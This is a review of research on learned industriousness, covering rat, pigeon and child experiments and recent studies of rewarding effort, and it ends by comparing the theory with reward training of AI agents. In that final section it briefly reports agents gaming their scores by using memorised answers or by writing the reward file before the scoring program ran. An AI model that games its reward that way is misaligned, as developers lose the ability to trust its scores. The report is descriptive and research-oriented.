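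A related explanation is that having control over events may make animals more active. It comes from research on learned helplessness, which found that animals exposed to shocks they cannot control often become passive later. Some evidence supports it. Rats and people who could control what happened to them later learned slow tasks better than those with no such experience. But a rat that runs once for each pellet has as much control over its food as a rat that runs five times, so control cannot explain why only the five-trip rats became more willing to press the heavy lever.

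### Work that makes the reward more attractive

Hard work might also make the reward seem better. The equation from the worked example shows how easily an experimenter could mistake this for learned industriousness. A rat valued each option as its reward minus *a* times its effort, and *a* was 0.25 before training. Now keep *a* at 0.25, but suppose that the rat comes to value each pellet at *v* instead of 1:

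heavy lever = 2v − 1.5

light lever = v − 0.25

A rat that values pellets more than 25% above their old worth switches to the heavy lever, just as it would if it minded effort less. Offering one pellet for either lever would not distinguish these two kinds of rat, because both would choose the light one. Changing the reward might, because a rat whose training with food only made food more attractive should work no harder for water. Eisenberger's rats worked for food in both phases, so they were not tested this way.

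Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance gives one reason why a reward might become more attractive after effort. People feel uncomfortable when their actions conflict with their beliefs, and they often change the beliefs to reduce the discomfort. In a 1959 experiment by Aronson and Mills, people who had gone through a difficult initiation found the group they joined more attractive than people who had gone through an easy one did. In 1962 Lawrence and Festinger applied the idea to animals and proposed that a rat that works hard for food finds extra attractions in the activity, the food or the place where it eats.

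Early tests did not support the dissonance explanation, because animals did not prefer cues that had accompanied occasional food to cues that had accompanied food every time. Lawrence and Festinger objected that frequent food makes a cue more rewarding, which could hide the effect of dissonance. Mirsky avoided this problem in 1975 by making rats run up a slope, which takes more effort without making food less frequent. In his first experiment, hungry rats chose a level alley over a sloping one, confirming that they disliked the slope. Other rats then ran for food in both kinds of alley, each ending in its own goal box. When these rats later chose between the two goal boxes, they did not prefer the one at the end of the slope.

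Mirsky measured attractiveness directly, which most of the transfer experiments did not. He found no preference, but his experiment could have missed a small one, and he tested the places where rats found food rather than the food itself. Eisenberger added that dissonance in people seems to occur only when they feel they chose the unpleasant task. The schoolchildren who earned tokens for spelling had no choice about taking part, and they still worked harder at mathematics afterwards.

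Thomas Zentall, a psychologist at the University of Kentucky, proposed a simpler mechanism that doesn't depend on the animal having beliefs, which he calls within-trial contrast in *Animals Prefer Reinforcement that Follows Greater Effort*. He proposes that work leaves an animal in a worse state, food improves that state, and the animal values the food by the size of the improvement. More work leaves the animal in a worse state before it eats, so the improvement is larger.

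His main evidence comes from an experiment he published with three colleagues in 2000. On some trials, a pigeon pecked a white key once to bring up a pair of colours. On others, it pecked 20 times to bring up a different pair. Choosing the correct colour earned the same food in both cases. When the researchers later offered the two correct colours together, the pigeons chose the 20-peck colour 69.3% of the time.

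Other laboratories reported similar results. In one study, most starlings preferred a colour they had reached by flying the length of their cage 16 times over one that had taken four flights. In a version for people, participants clicked a mouse once or 20 times to see pairs of shapes, and 65.2% of the time they chose the shapes that had followed 20 clicks. Most of them could not say which shapes had taken more clicks, so they were probably not justifying their work to themselves.

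Zentall expects the same effect after any unpleasant event, including a wait. When a signal showed pigeons that a six-second delay was coming, they later chose the colour that had followed the delay 65.4% of the time. Eisenberger's theory requires active work, so it does not predict this effect from waiting.

Zentall also suggests that contrast could explain learned industriousness. A task may seem easier to someone who has just done harder work, and harder to someone who has just done easy work. This could account for some short experiments with students, but it does not fit other results. The students who compared cartoons for two people had all done the same mixture of hard and easy work, so the essay should have seemed equally demanding to all of them, but they still wrote more for the person who had asked for more. The rats that learned to run five trips per pellet also kept choosing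 the heavy lever through 12 test sessions, a long time for the memory of earlier work to make a lever seem light.

The pigeon result is in dispute. In 2007, Marco Vasconcelos, Peter Urcuioli and Karen Lionello-DeNolf published six failed attempts to reproduce it. According to the abstract, reprinted in Behaviorist Book Club's *Failure to replicate the "work ethic" effect in pigeons*, the first five experiments compared one peck with 20 or 40, and the birds were mostly indifferent between the colours that followed. In the sixth, the pigeons took considerably longer to start pecking when a trial required more work. They evidently disliked the extra work, as the contrast explanation requires, but they still did not prefer the colour that followed it.

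Zentall and Singer replied that the birds might have had too little training. Vasconcelos, Urcuioli and Lionello-DeNolf (2007), in *When Is a Failure to Replicate Not a Type II Error?*, answered that multiple attempts had failed to reproduce the original effect. According to *Within-trial contrast* (2008), an article supporting the contrast account, pigeons often need 35 to 65 sessions of training. Vasconcelos and Urcuioli (2009), in *Extensive Training is Insufficient to Produce the Work-Ethic Effect in Pigeons*, then gave pigeons at least 60 extra sessions in each of two experiments, one using the original method and the other a method like that used with starlings. Neither experiment produced a significant preference.

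Zentall's later review still recommends long training and does not discuss the 2009 experiments. It does fairly point out that an earlier experiment that failed to find the effect had only four pigeons, which chose the colour that followed more work about 62% of the time. The effect may be real but small, or it may depend on details that nobody has identified. The evidence from pigeons is too uncertain to support an explanation of results in other animals.

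Arantes and Grace also failed to find a reliable preference. In his defence, Zentall suggested that their pigeons' earlier work for infrequent food might have made 20 pecks less unpleasant, which would have reduced the contrast between the work and the food. If so, the birds had become more industrious in Eisenberger's sense.

In Zentall's account, the reward gains value because the work before it remains unpleasant, whereas in Eisenberger's the work becomes less unpleasant because reward has followed it. Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018) draw the same distinction in *The Effort Paradox*, between the value that effort adds to its products and the value of effort itself. A pigeon that prefers a colour it had to work for might be no more willing to work for it again. So even a reliable preference for hard-won rewards would not show that animals had become industrious, and failures to find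 that preference in pigeons do not show that animals cannot become industrious.

### Whether rewards reduce interest

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan objected that rewarding people for an activity can make them less interested in it. According to their theory, people enjoy an activity more when it makes them feel competent and when they feel they chose it freely. A reward for taking part or finishing feels controlling and so reduces interest. A reward for doing well also shows people that they are competent, so overall it could either raise or lower interest.

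In a typical experiment, participants solve puzzles or draw pictures, and some receive a reward. The researchers then withdraw the reward and let everyone continue or do something else. If the rewarded participants spend less of this free time on the task than the others, the researchers conclude that the reward has reduced their interest in it.

Deci and Ryan's theory that rewards can reduce interest in the activity that earned them seems to contradict learned industriousness, but Eisenberger studied effort on other activities. A boy who earns prizes for drawing might draw less once the prizes stop and still work harder at arithmetic. Most of the training in Eisenberger's experiments was also dull, so participants had little interest to lose.

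Eisenberger and Judy Cameron nevertheless challenged the objection itself in *Detrimental Effects of Reward* (1996), using Cameron and Pierce's 1994 meta-analysis of 96 experiments. Praise increased the free time people spent on a task by 0.38 standard deviations. Among expected tangible rewards, such as money or toys, only those given for just taking part reliably reduced that time. No kind of reward reliably reduced how much people said they liked the task.

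Eisenberger and Cameron also proposed other reasons why people might spend less free time on a task after being rewarded for it. They may be tired of the task after doing it a lot, disappointed that the reward has stopped, or discouraged because the reward never depended on what they did. The first two effects should be temporary. As evidence, Eisenberger and Cameron cite four studies that observed the same people over several sessions before, during and after reward, none of which found a decline. However, those studies had no unrewarded group to show how interest would have changed without reward.

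Deci, Ryan and Richard Koestner published a larger meta-analysis in 1999, covering 128 experiments. It found that all three kinds of tangible reward reduced free time. The categories in the two analyses are similar but not identical. The figures are differences from unrewarded groups in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals for the earlier analysis:

| Reward given for | Cameron and Pierce, 1994 | Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999 |
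|---|---|---|
| Taking part | −0.29 (−0.39 to −0.18) | −0.40 |
| Finishing the task | −0.12 (−0.32 to 0.08) | −0.36 |
| Doing well | −0.13 (−0.34 to 0.06) | −0.28 |

The earlier analysis had only eight studies in each of the last two rows, and their intervals are wide enough to include a loss as large as the one from rewards for taking part. The data therefore did not justify treating the rewards in those rows as harmless. Deci and his colleagues also objected that Cameron and Pierce had mixed interesting tasks with dull ones, which would hide a loss of interest that can occur only on interesting tasks.

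Cameron, Banko and Pierce accepted part of this in a further meta-analysis in 2001. They found that rewards increased the free time people spent on dull tasks. Expected, tangible rewards reduced the free time people spent on interesting tasks when the rewards were only loosely tied to performance. The two sides still disagreed about rewards for doing well, but they agreed that praise usually helps and that paying people just to take part in something they already enjoy can do harm.

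Rewarding people for hard work is less likely to reduce their interest in a task than rewarding them just for turning up, particularly when the work is tedious. Eisenberger pointed out in 1992 that Deci and Ryan's own reviews had found no loss of interest when rewards depended on steady improvement. In a later problem-solving experiment, people who earned a dollar for each correct solution while the required standard rose spent more of their free time on the task than those who were unpaid or faced a constant standard. The researchers thought an extension of Eisenberger's theory best explained this. But the participants went back to the same kind of task, so the result concerns interest in that task and gives little evidence about whether effort carries over to very different tasks.

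Studies of creativity come closer to testing transfer, and their results conflict. In 1960, Maltzman praised college students for giving new associations to the same words, and they later thought of more original uses for ordinary objects. But when Hennessey and Amabile gave children a positive evaluation of their paintings, the children later made less creative collages than children who received no evaluation.

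Eisenberger and Cameron argue that a reward's effect depends on what it is given for. Praise for original ideas should make the effort of original thinking less unpleasant, while reward for familiar or easy work should have the opposite effect. But Maltzman's students may simply have learned that the researcher wanted unusual answers, as Eisenberger and Cameron acknowledge. The students' results, like those of the children who copied nonsense words, could reflect either a change in how they felt about effort or a good guess about what the researcher wanted.

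## Larger tests since 2022

Since 2022, psychologists have tested Eisenberger's theory on larger samples of people, and several have registered their predictions and planned analyses before collecting data. They have also worked harder to stop participants from guessing what the researcher wants.

### Paying for effort that the heart reveals

*Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor* (Clay, Mlynski and colleagues, 2022) first tested 121 students at a German university. The students did 15 rounds of the N-back memory task at three levels of difficulty. After each round they saw how much they had earned, between 1 and 60 cents, but nobody told them what determined the amount.

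The 63 students in the trained group could earn 1 to 5 cents a round at the easiest level, 10 to 15 at the middle level and 40 to 60 at the hardest. Within each range, a student earned more the more her heart's pre-ejection period shortened from its resting value. She earned nothing for a round if all the heart and blood-pressure measures showed that she had stopped trying. The 58 control students could earn the same amounts, but received them at random. Accuracy did not affect anyone's pay as long as they got at least half the answers right, which they did in virtually every round.

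Everyone then did 50 addition problems, each with four numbers that appeared one at a time. The students chose among five levels of difficulty and could change level as they went. The easiest level used numbers between 1 and 3, and the hardest used numbers between 7 and 35. They knew they would get no pay or feedback. The experimenter had also told them, falsely, that nobody could see their screens, and the researchers excluded seven students who suspected the lie. The remaining students therefore had less reason than the schoolchildren in the 1985 experiment to choose hard problems to please someone.

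The trained students chose an average difficulty level of 3.10 and the control students 2.87. The p-value was 0.029 after adjusting for how good the students thought they were at mathematics, and 0.055 without the adjustment. People who feel good at mathematics tend to choose harder problems, so the adjustment can make the comparison more precise. But the students rated their ability at the end of the session, when the training or the problems could have influenced their answers. Because the difference is statistically significant only with this adjustment, the result is suggestive at best.

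The trained students also scored higher on a questionnaire about achievement motivation, which included items about enjoying situations that let them use their abilities. Two later online studies included similar questions and found no difference.

### Five online repetitions

Clay and colleagues then ran the experiment five times on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, with a total of 1,457 participants. They could not measure heart activity online, so the trained groups' pay depended only on the difficulty of each round. They registered their analyses in advance for all but the first study. The table gives the difference between the groups in standard deviations. A positive number means the trained group chose harder problems.

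| Study | Trained | Control | Difference (95% confidence interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 107 | 121 | 0.23 (−0.03 to 0.49) | 0.083 |
| 2b | 138 | 117 | 0.04 (−0.21 to 0.29) | 0.75 |
| 2c | 129 | 112 | 0.29 (0.03 to 0.54) | 0.026 |
| 2d | 113 | 120 | 0.21 (−0.04 to 0.47) | 0.10 |
| 2e | 258 | 242 | 0.29 (0.11 to 0.46) | 0.001 |
| Pooled | 745 | 712 | 0.22 (0.12 to 0.33) | below 0.0001 |

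Three of the five studies were not significant at 0.05, which is expected for studies of these sizes if the true difference is 0.22. A study of about 240 people would then find a significant result roughly 40% of the time, and a study of 500 people roughly 70% of the time, so about two of the five should be significant. The estimates also vary no more than expected by chance. The researchers say these were all the studies they ran with this online design, so the pooled figure does not leave out any failures.

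An exclusion rule may have inflated the difference. To remove people who were not trying, the researchers excluded anyone who earned less than 200 cents on the memory task. In the trained groups, most of the money came from the hardest rounds, so a participant who failed three of the five hardest rounds would usually be excluded. A control participant with the same failures would usually stay in, because control pay did not depend on difficulty. However, about one control participant in 20 would be excluded through bad luck alone, even after passing every round.

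The rule could therefore have left the trained groups with slightly more people who were good at hard mental work, and such people might choose harder problems without any training. This bias is probably small, because participants passed more than 93% of the rounds, and the trained and control groups were equally accurate on addition problems of the same difficulty. But the effect is also small, so even a slight bias matters.

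### How large the effect is

With a difference of 0.22 standard deviations, a randomly chosen trained person would have chosen harder problems than a randomly chosen control person about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if training had no effect. The confidence interval corresponds to 53% to 59%. In the laboratory experiment, the standard deviation was about two-thirds of a level on the five-level scale, so a difference of 0.22 standard deviations would be about 0.15 of a level.

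Knowing that someone had been through the training would therefore barely help you predict which problems they would choose. However, the training lasted only about 15 minutes, whereas Eisenberger's theory concerns years of reward. You cannot estimate the effect of a childhood of rewarded effort by multiplying up the effect of a short session, because that effect might level off with more training or wear off by the next day. The preference for harder problems lasted through all 50 problems, about 20 minutes, but Clay and colleagues did not test anyone later.

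An experiment would need about 325 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size. The two 1979 experiments with patients and schoolchildren had 23 participants in total, so effects this small could have reached significance there only by luck. The true effects in those experiments may also have been larger, since the patients' training was spread over several occasions.

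### Choosing hard problems for no reward

These results do not quite match Eisenberger's prediction. He expected trained people to do more work for a larger reward, but still to choose the easier task when the rewards were equal. In these experiments no level of difficulty earned a reward, so both he and Hull would have expected everyone to choose the easiest one. Instead, the control students' choices averaged close to the middle of the scale.

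One possible explanation is that hard problems offered a reward of their own, such as satisfaction or relief from boredom. The earlier equation, with numbers invented again, can show how this would work. Suppose a problem at level *k* takes *k* units of effort and gives satisfaction worth *k* − 0.1*k*². Its value is then

value = k − 0.1k² − a × k

where *a* is how much the person minds each unit of effort. If *a* is 0.4, the best choice is level 3, which is worth 0.9, against 0.8 for levels 2 and 4. If training lowers *a* to 0.2, the best choice becomes level 4, which is worth 1.6, against 1.5 for levels 3 and 5. The trained person still minds effort, but now minds it less than the extra satisfaction is worth.

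Clay and colleagues draw the bolder conclusion that effort itself became valuable to the trained participants. They also suggest that people may avoid demanding tasks because of what they have learned, rather than because of a universal law. The participants' choices fit this interpretation, but they fit the equation above equally well, and in that equation effort is unpleasant throughout. A modest shift in choices after 15 minutes also cannot show that people's general dislike of effort comes from learning.

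### What random pay may have taught the control group

Control participants might earn one cent for concentrating hard on a difficult round and then 60 cents for an easy one, which could have taught them that effort makes no difference. Eisenberger's theory predicts that rewarding easy work as generously as hard work makes people less willing to work hard, so part of the gap may come from control participants becoming less industrious.

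Other research makes this plausible. *Motivation to exert effort dynamically adapts to reward context and environmental controllability* offered people rewards for doing calculations, and independently varied the size of the rewards and how much control people had over them. People's willingness to work adjusted to both.

Clay and colleagues had no untrained group and did not measure people's choices before training. Their results therefore show that the two kinds of pay led to different choices, but not how much of the difference came from rewarding effort.

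Paying the control group for accuracy avoids this problem because it gives them some control over what they earn. Oberhollenzer did this in Vienna and found no reliable difference in how hard the two groups worked on unpaid additions afterwards, but the study was far too small to detect a difference of 0.22.

### Whether people learned to like effort or difficult tasks

Clay and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have learned to associate reward with demanding tasks rather than with effort. For example, a participant might choose harder problems because hard rounds had paid well, whether or not working hard felt better.

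The pay rule makes this a serious possibility even in the laboratory experiment. A student who barely tried still earned at least 40 cents on each of the hardest rounds, while no amount of effort earned more than 5 cents on the easiest. Heart activity affected pay within the range set for each difficulty level, but most of the variation in pay came from difficulty. In the online studies, all of the intended difference between the groups came from difficulty.

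The researchers think a 15-minute session is unlikely to create a habit of choosing hard tasks, especially since participants knew that the pay had stopped. That is reasonable, but if 15 minutes is too short to form such a habit, it may also be too short to change how effort feels, which is their own explanation.

There is also weak evidence that effort mattered separately from difficulty. Among the trained students, those whose hearts had shown more effort than others at the same level of the memory task tended to choose harder addition problems later (a correlation of −0.26, negative because the pre-ejection period shortens with effort, p = 0.038). Among the control students the correlation was almost exactly zero, but the difference between the two correlations was not significant (p = 0.19).

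If training made effort less unpleasant, trained people might also try harder at problems of a given difficulty. Heart measurements during the additions showed no such difference between the groups (p = 0.28), and neither did accuracy. This may reflect the task more than a flaw in the theory, because a sum has one right answer and leaves little room for extra work once a person has found it. Eisenberger often used essays, which people can keep working on.

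### Rewarding effort and rewarding success

Clay and colleagues argue that people usually avoid effort, even if rewarding it can make them like it, because ordinary life mostly rewards success and people fail more often at hard tasks than at easy ones. A person rewarded only for succeeding may therefore learn that the feeling of effort signals likely failure. Effort would then become unpleasant in itself, through the same learning process that can make it rewarding.

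Suppose a pupil solves nine of ten easy problems and five of ten hard ones. If her teacher gives a token for each correct answer, she earns an average of 0.9 tokens per easy problem and 0.5 per hard one, so she has reason to dislike working hard. If the teacher gives a token for each serious attempt, both kinds of problem earn one token. If the teacher gives one token for each easy problem solved and two for each hard one, easy problems earn 0.9 tokens on average and hard ones earn 1.0. Rewarding success therefore discourages effort only if hard problems earn less on average than easy ones.

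This fits Eisenberger's own view that hard work has to succeed, and it may help to explain Ferer's null result with thirteen-year-olds.

The laboratory data support part of the argument. Harder rounds of the memory task led to more effort and much lower accuracy. But people who tried harder than others were no more accurate (p = 0.95), and Kraus and colleagues also found no significant relationship between heart measures of effort and performance on the N-back task. A scheme that paid for accuracy would therefore have paid people little or nothing extra for trying harder. Neither study rewarded a group for success alone, so they do not show that such pay makes effort more unpleasant.

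In *An experimental manipulation of the value of effort* (2024), Lin, Westbrook, Fan and Inzlicht rewarded some adults for choosing harder versions of a task and others for performing well. They then tested whether people kept choosing harder versions after the rewards stopped (near transfer) and whether they chose harder versions of an unrelated task that had never been rewarded (far transfer).

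The evidence for near transfer was limited, and the evidence for far transfer was mixed. These results are weaker than Clay's, and one likely reason is that the comparison group was paid for performance rather than at random. Performance pay gives people some reason to try, while random pay gives them none, so the training would produce a smaller difference between groups. If that is right, part of the difference in the earlier study came from the effect of random pay on the control groups.

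Near transfer should also be easier to get than far transfer, because the person faces the same choices as before, only without the reward. Limited evidence at that stage suggests that being paid for hard choices had not changed people's preferences much. The result is compatible with a small effect like the one Clay found, but it does not support the idea that rewarding effort reliably makes people seek out effort.

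Brooker and Lo Iacono (2025) checked the original study's analysis in *A Comment on "An Experimental Manipulation of the Value of Effort"*. They reproduced the results for all eight hypotheses and found only minor typing and rounding errors in the confidence intervals. The original study used Bayesian models, which combine the data with prior assumptions about how large an effect is likely to be. The results held when Brooker and Lo Iacono changed these priors and ran the calculations for longer.

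This shows that the published numbers follow from the data and do not depend on one choice of assumptions. Nobody collected new data, so it is not a replication and cannot show whether another group of people would behave the same way.

Later papers have not always repeated the original caution. *Practice what you preach* (Wang, Radovanovic and colleagues, 2024) reports that adults whom Lin's team rewarded for effort kept choosing harder levels after the rewards ended, but does not mention that the evidence was limited. Kraus and colleagues are more careful, describing the results as similar to Clay's but weaker.

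### Smiling after hard sums

Clay's experiments measured people's choices, so they could not show whether effort felt any better. Kraus and colleagues looked for a change in feeling and found one. People who had earned money for effort showed more activity in the smiling muscle after they finished hard problems.

Their pay rule tested the theory better than Clay's because it paid for effort at the same rate whatever the round's difficulty.

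The researchers had registered predictions in advance for eight comparisons between the groups (two muscles at three stages, plus two ratings). Only smiling after the problems differed. The difference in smiling after hard problems (p < 0.001) is unlikely to be a chance result of making eight comparisons. For the ratings of liking, the data were more than 5,000 times as likely if the groups did not differ as if they did.

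The researchers also excluded 11 people from the trained group but only 3 from the control group, a difference larger than chance would usually produce (p = 0.026). Five of the 11 had problems with the heart electrodes, which the researchers put down to bad luck. The exclusions probably did not create the effect, but they make the two groups less comparable than they were after random assignment.

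As in Clay's laboratory experiment, heart measurements showed no more effort in the trained group than in the control group during the additions (p = 0.33). Participants in this study could not choose harder problems, so it gives no evidence that the training made anyone do more work.

### Stickers for trying

Wang and colleagues tested 80 children aged four and five in the United States and Canada, most of whom had not yet encountered grades. An experimenter told every child that trying your best is the most important thing. The children then played four picture-search games, circling hidden objects on paper. Half earned a sticker for every 24 seconds they kept trying, and the other half earned one for every object they found. Each game lasted up to two minutes, but a child could end it sooner by ringing a bell.

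The researchers described the first group as getting a consistent message and the second as getting a mixed one, because an adult had praised the second group's effort and then rewarded its results. Both groups found about 17 of 20 possible objects and earned similar numbers of stickers, so neither success nor the amount of reward explains later differences between them.

Each child then got a puzzle box that looked openable but was glued shut. The experimenter offered no stickers, worked at a computer and avoided eye contact. The children who had earned stickers for trying kept trying to open the box for longer (p = 0.01). Based on the test statistic, a child from that group would outlast one from the other group about 66% of the time. The effect is larger than Clay's 56%, but the estimate is much less precise because each group had 40 children.

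The children moved from searching pictures to opening a box, so the result counts as transfer to a different task. But conditioning is a doubtful explanation, because the groups already differed in the first picture game, when the children had heard the rule but had little or no experience of being rewarded under it. They were responding to what the adult had told them. Conditioning does not require such instructions, and a rat could not understand them.

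The children may also have expected stickers for the box, since the experimenter said that it was a new game but not that there would be no stickers. Or they may have been trying to please an adult who had praised and rewarded trying, even though she was not watching. The researchers ruled out one simple alternative, that the children with the mixed message had stopped trusting the experimenter. When a second experimenter asked the children about this, both groups gave an average rating of about 3.5 out of 4.

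The study also does not show that combining words and stickers mattered. Every child heard the message about effort, so the stickers alone could have produced the difference. The researchers were running a further experiment that also varied the message, to separate its effect from that of the stickers.

Rewarding time also has a drawback. The children who earned stickers for trying took longer to find the same number of objects, and they searched no longer than the others after finding their last one. They may have worked more slowly because slowness was rewarded. A teacher who rewards hours of homework could get the same result, and would have trouble telling a persistent pupil from a slow one.

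### Praise for each step of a delayed task

Researchers chose the tasks in the studies above. In *Breaking Procrastination Down* (2026), 238 American adults each spent 15 minutes on something they had been putting off, such as housework or paperwork. One group just worked. A second group first recalled the satisfaction of crossing tasks off a list, then split their task into three to five steps and worked through them. A third group did the same and saw a message such as "You did it!" after each step.

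The second and third groups differed only in whether they received praise. Halfway through, the people who received praise had a stronger desire to continue than those who had only split up the task (p = 0.022, a difference of about 0.43 standard deviations), but they did not report working more actively.

Afterwards, everyone rated three statements on a seven-point scale:

| Statement | Worked as usual | Split the task | Split the task, with praise |
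|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyed putting in effort | 4.67 | 4.90 | 5.39 |
| Found being productive rewarding | 5.63 | not significantly different from either group | 6.14 |

The groups did not differ on the third statement, about how much effort they had put in (p = 0.93). Nor did they differ significantly on the average of all three statements (p = 0.075, after adjusting for how conscientious people said they were). The praise and no-praise groups did differ when the researchers dropped the effort statement and averaged the other two (p = 0.031). Dropping it makes sense because it measures something else, but the researchers had not preregistered this analysis, so readers cannot know whether they would have chosen it if the average of all three had shown a significant difference.

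The researchers also did not assign participants to groups at random. They posted three studies with identical descriptions on Prolific, a recruitment website, and people picked one. The choice was therefore probably close to chance, and the groups did not differ noticeably in mood or in how unpleasant they found their tasks beforehand. The researchers dropped 141 of the 379 entries, 67 of them because people reported working for less than 10 or more than 20 minutes, but including those 67 did not change the main pattern.

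People who received praise said that effort was more rewarding, but praise had no significant effect on how unpleasant they found the task, which is the result most relevant to Eisenberger's theory. Participants rated the task's unpleasantness before and after working on it. The ratings fell slightly in all three groups, by 0.39 points in the first, 0.56 in the second and 0.58 in the third, and the differences between groups were not significant (p = 0.46).

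The theory could still be right, because a task can be unpleasant for reasons other than effort, such as worry about a tax bill. The completion rates are less informative, because between 91% and 95% of each group finished within the 15 minutes, which left almost no room for a difference. Participants were also working on the same task that had earned the praise, so even a clear increase in effort would not have shown transfer to a new task.

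## What is strengthened when an AI system is rewarded for finishing long tasks

Eisenberger had to infer what reward changes inside a rat or a student. Developers of AI systems write the rule that determines how reward changes the system, so they know that it makes some actions more probable and others less, but they cannot tell in advance how far the change will spread to tasks outside training.

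### How reward trains an agent

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it gives a probability to every possible token, including one or two special tokens that end the response. Researchers call the rule that gives these probabilities the *policy*. An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a search engine or a command line. It writes a command, receives the result and writes another, until it gives a final answer or runs out of turns.

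An agent can therefore stop by ending a response or by giving a final answer instead of another command. *Learning When to Continue and When to Stop* (He, Yi and colleagues, 2026) measures the first kind of stopping by adding up the probabilities of the tokens that end a response, and counts everything else as continuing.

Experiments by He and colleagues also show that stopping too soon can cause failure. A small model failed 210 mathematics problems that a copy of it solved after seeing the reference solution. In 93 of these, the failed answer was shorter than the copy's. When the researchers removed the end of those 93 answers and had the copy continue them, it reached the correct answer in 34. The copy had seen the solutions, so the original model would probably have corrected fewer on its own.

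To train an agent by reward, developers have it attempt the same task several times, and a program scores each attempt, for example by running tests on the code. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes a common method in which each attempt's credit is its score minus the average score of the other attempts at the task. If two of four attempts succeed and score 1, and two fail and score 0, each success gets a credit of 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 and each failure gets 0 − 2/3 = −2/3. Training then raises the probability of every action in the successful attempts and lowers the probability of every action in the failed ones. If all four succeed or all four fail, every credit is zero and the probabilities don't change.

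Rewarding a successful attempt makes all the actions in it more likely, which may include a pointless search and a wrong command as well as the decision to try again after an error. Over many attempts, pointless actions appear about as often in failures as in successes, so the increases and decreases in their probability roughly cancel. On long tasks, continuing after a setback appears more often in successes, because an agent that gives up early fails, so continuing becomes more likely overall.

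Some developers give credit more selectively. In *Apodex 1.1* (2026), training keeps the completed early part of an attempt and concentrates on the segment that needed an important correction.

Long tasks are hard to train on because the score comes only at the end. *Tev* (2026) adds rewards for progress along the way, and *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) predicts the final score from the first part of an attempt. *KLong* (2026) trains on tasks that can take more than 12 hours and raises the time limit in stages. McCuller and colleagues also raised the demands on their rats gradually.

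### What improves with this training

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared agents before and after training that rewarded whole attempts. The trained agents succeeded more often when they had many turns. With few turns their advantage was smaller, and on some tasks they did worse than before training.

The researchers then put the trained and untrained versions of an agent in identical situations and compared their next actions, which they could do reliably for two tasks, programming and a game of crossing a grid of ice without falling into a hole. The trained agent chose the better action in only 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of the game situations. When the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. After such a mistake, the trained agent also finished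 the programming task 38.5% of the time, against 22.9% for the untrained agent.

We would expect this if reward had strengthened the tendency to keep going after something goes wrong. But the trained agent also chose better repairs, so the result does not isolate persistence. A student who has learned to find her own mistakes will work longer at a problem than one who has not, even if both find effort equally unpleasant.

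### Comparison with Eisenberger's theory

The unpleasant sensation of effort in Eisenberger's theory has no evident counterpart in a language model. A long attempt uses more computation than a short one, but if only success is rewarded, both earn the same reward when they succeed within the limit. Training therefore doesn't favor the short attempt, and there is no reason to expect the model to follow the law of least effort.

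Developers can supply a cost by putting a price on length. Kleinman, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *e1*, express the trade-off as

net reward = R − λT

where R is the reward for the task, T is the number of tokens and λ is the cost of each token. This has the same form as the earlier equation for the rat, with λ in place of *a*. But *a* describes the rat, and training could lower it. The developer or user chooses λ, and rewarding the agent for long work leaves it where it was. An agent can still become more persistent, because training acts directly on the probability of continuing.

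Training an AI agent raises the probability of whatever actions came before a high score, as food strengthens lever pressing. This differs from the classical conditioning that Eisenberger proposed because no feeling has to change. Amsel's frustration theory may be a closer parallel. An agent that often reaches a reward after error messages could learn to continue after them, much as Amsel's rats learned to keep running despite disappointment.

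Transfer in Eisenberger's theory depends on different tasks producing similar sensations. In AI systems, transfer could instead occur because one network handles every task, so a change that training makes for the sake of programming can also alter how the agent searches for information. *GLM-5* (2026) describes joint training of one model on software engineering, command-line work and difficult searches. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialists by reward, then training a single network to imitate more than ten of them, each in its own field. Rewarding one specialist's persistence cannot affect another specialist, but the habits of all of them end up in one network, where they might or might not merge.

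The largest practical difference is that a rat that must press five times per pellet is certain to eat if it presses enough, while an AI agent can work for hours and earn nothing. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open-source models, reports testing each scoring program with empty, wrong, truncated and partly correct answers, all of which must score 0, so a failed attempt earns nothing however many steps it took.

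Clay and colleagues worried that rewarding only success teaches people to avoid hard work, because hard problems bring less reward on average. This problem is smaller for AI agents. Developers assign the tasks, so an agent cannot learn to pick easy ones, and the usual credit rule compares attempts at the same task. If one attempt in four succeeds, that success gets a credit of 1. If three in four succeed, each success gets 1/3. A success on a hard task therefore changes the network more than a success on an easy one.

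Rewarding success strengthens any shortcut that produces it. *K2-Horizon* reports that agents could score full marks on some tasks by using a table of 25 memorised answers, or by writing the reward file before the scoring program ran. The developers changed their system to block such tricks. Eisenberger and Masterson found that students rewarded for hard work cheated less, but an agent rewarded for successful cheating will cheat more.

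Some newer tasks reward partial progress. In *K2-Horizon*'s research tasks, the agent starts from working code and tries to improve a measurement, and its reward is the fraction of the gap it closes between the starting value and a target. If the code starts at 10 and the target is 20, reaching 15 gives a reward of 0.5. Further work can then increase the reward, as it usually does for people and animals.

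### A toy model of continuing and stopping

A toy model with invented numbers can show how persistence might spread between tasks. After each step, the agent continues with probability *p* or stops. If *p* is 0.8, it takes 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 steps on average. The log-odds of continuing are the natural logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), which is about 1.39 here. Suppose that they have two parts:

log-odds of continuing on task *i* = g + tᵢ

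The shared term *g* affects every task, and *tᵢ* affects only task *i*.

In this model, the standard credit rule changes the log-odds after an attempt of *n* steps in proportion to

credit × (n × (1 − p) − 1)

The agent continued *n* − 1 times and stopped once, and the formula sums the effects of these decisions. With *p* at 0.8, a successful attempt of 10 steps makes continuing more probable, one of 2 steps makes it less probable, and one of 5 steps has no effect because the single decision to stop cancels the four decisions to continue. Failed attempts have negative credit, so their effects are reversed. Training therefore increases persistence when successful attempts tend to be longer than failed ones, which is likely on long tasks. If quick attempts succeed more often, training reduces persistence, much as Eisenberger predicted for rewarded easy work.

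Suppose training on long tasks raises the log-odds by 2 on each of them. Then *p* rises to about 0.97 on those tasks, and the agent takes about 31 steps on average instead of 5.

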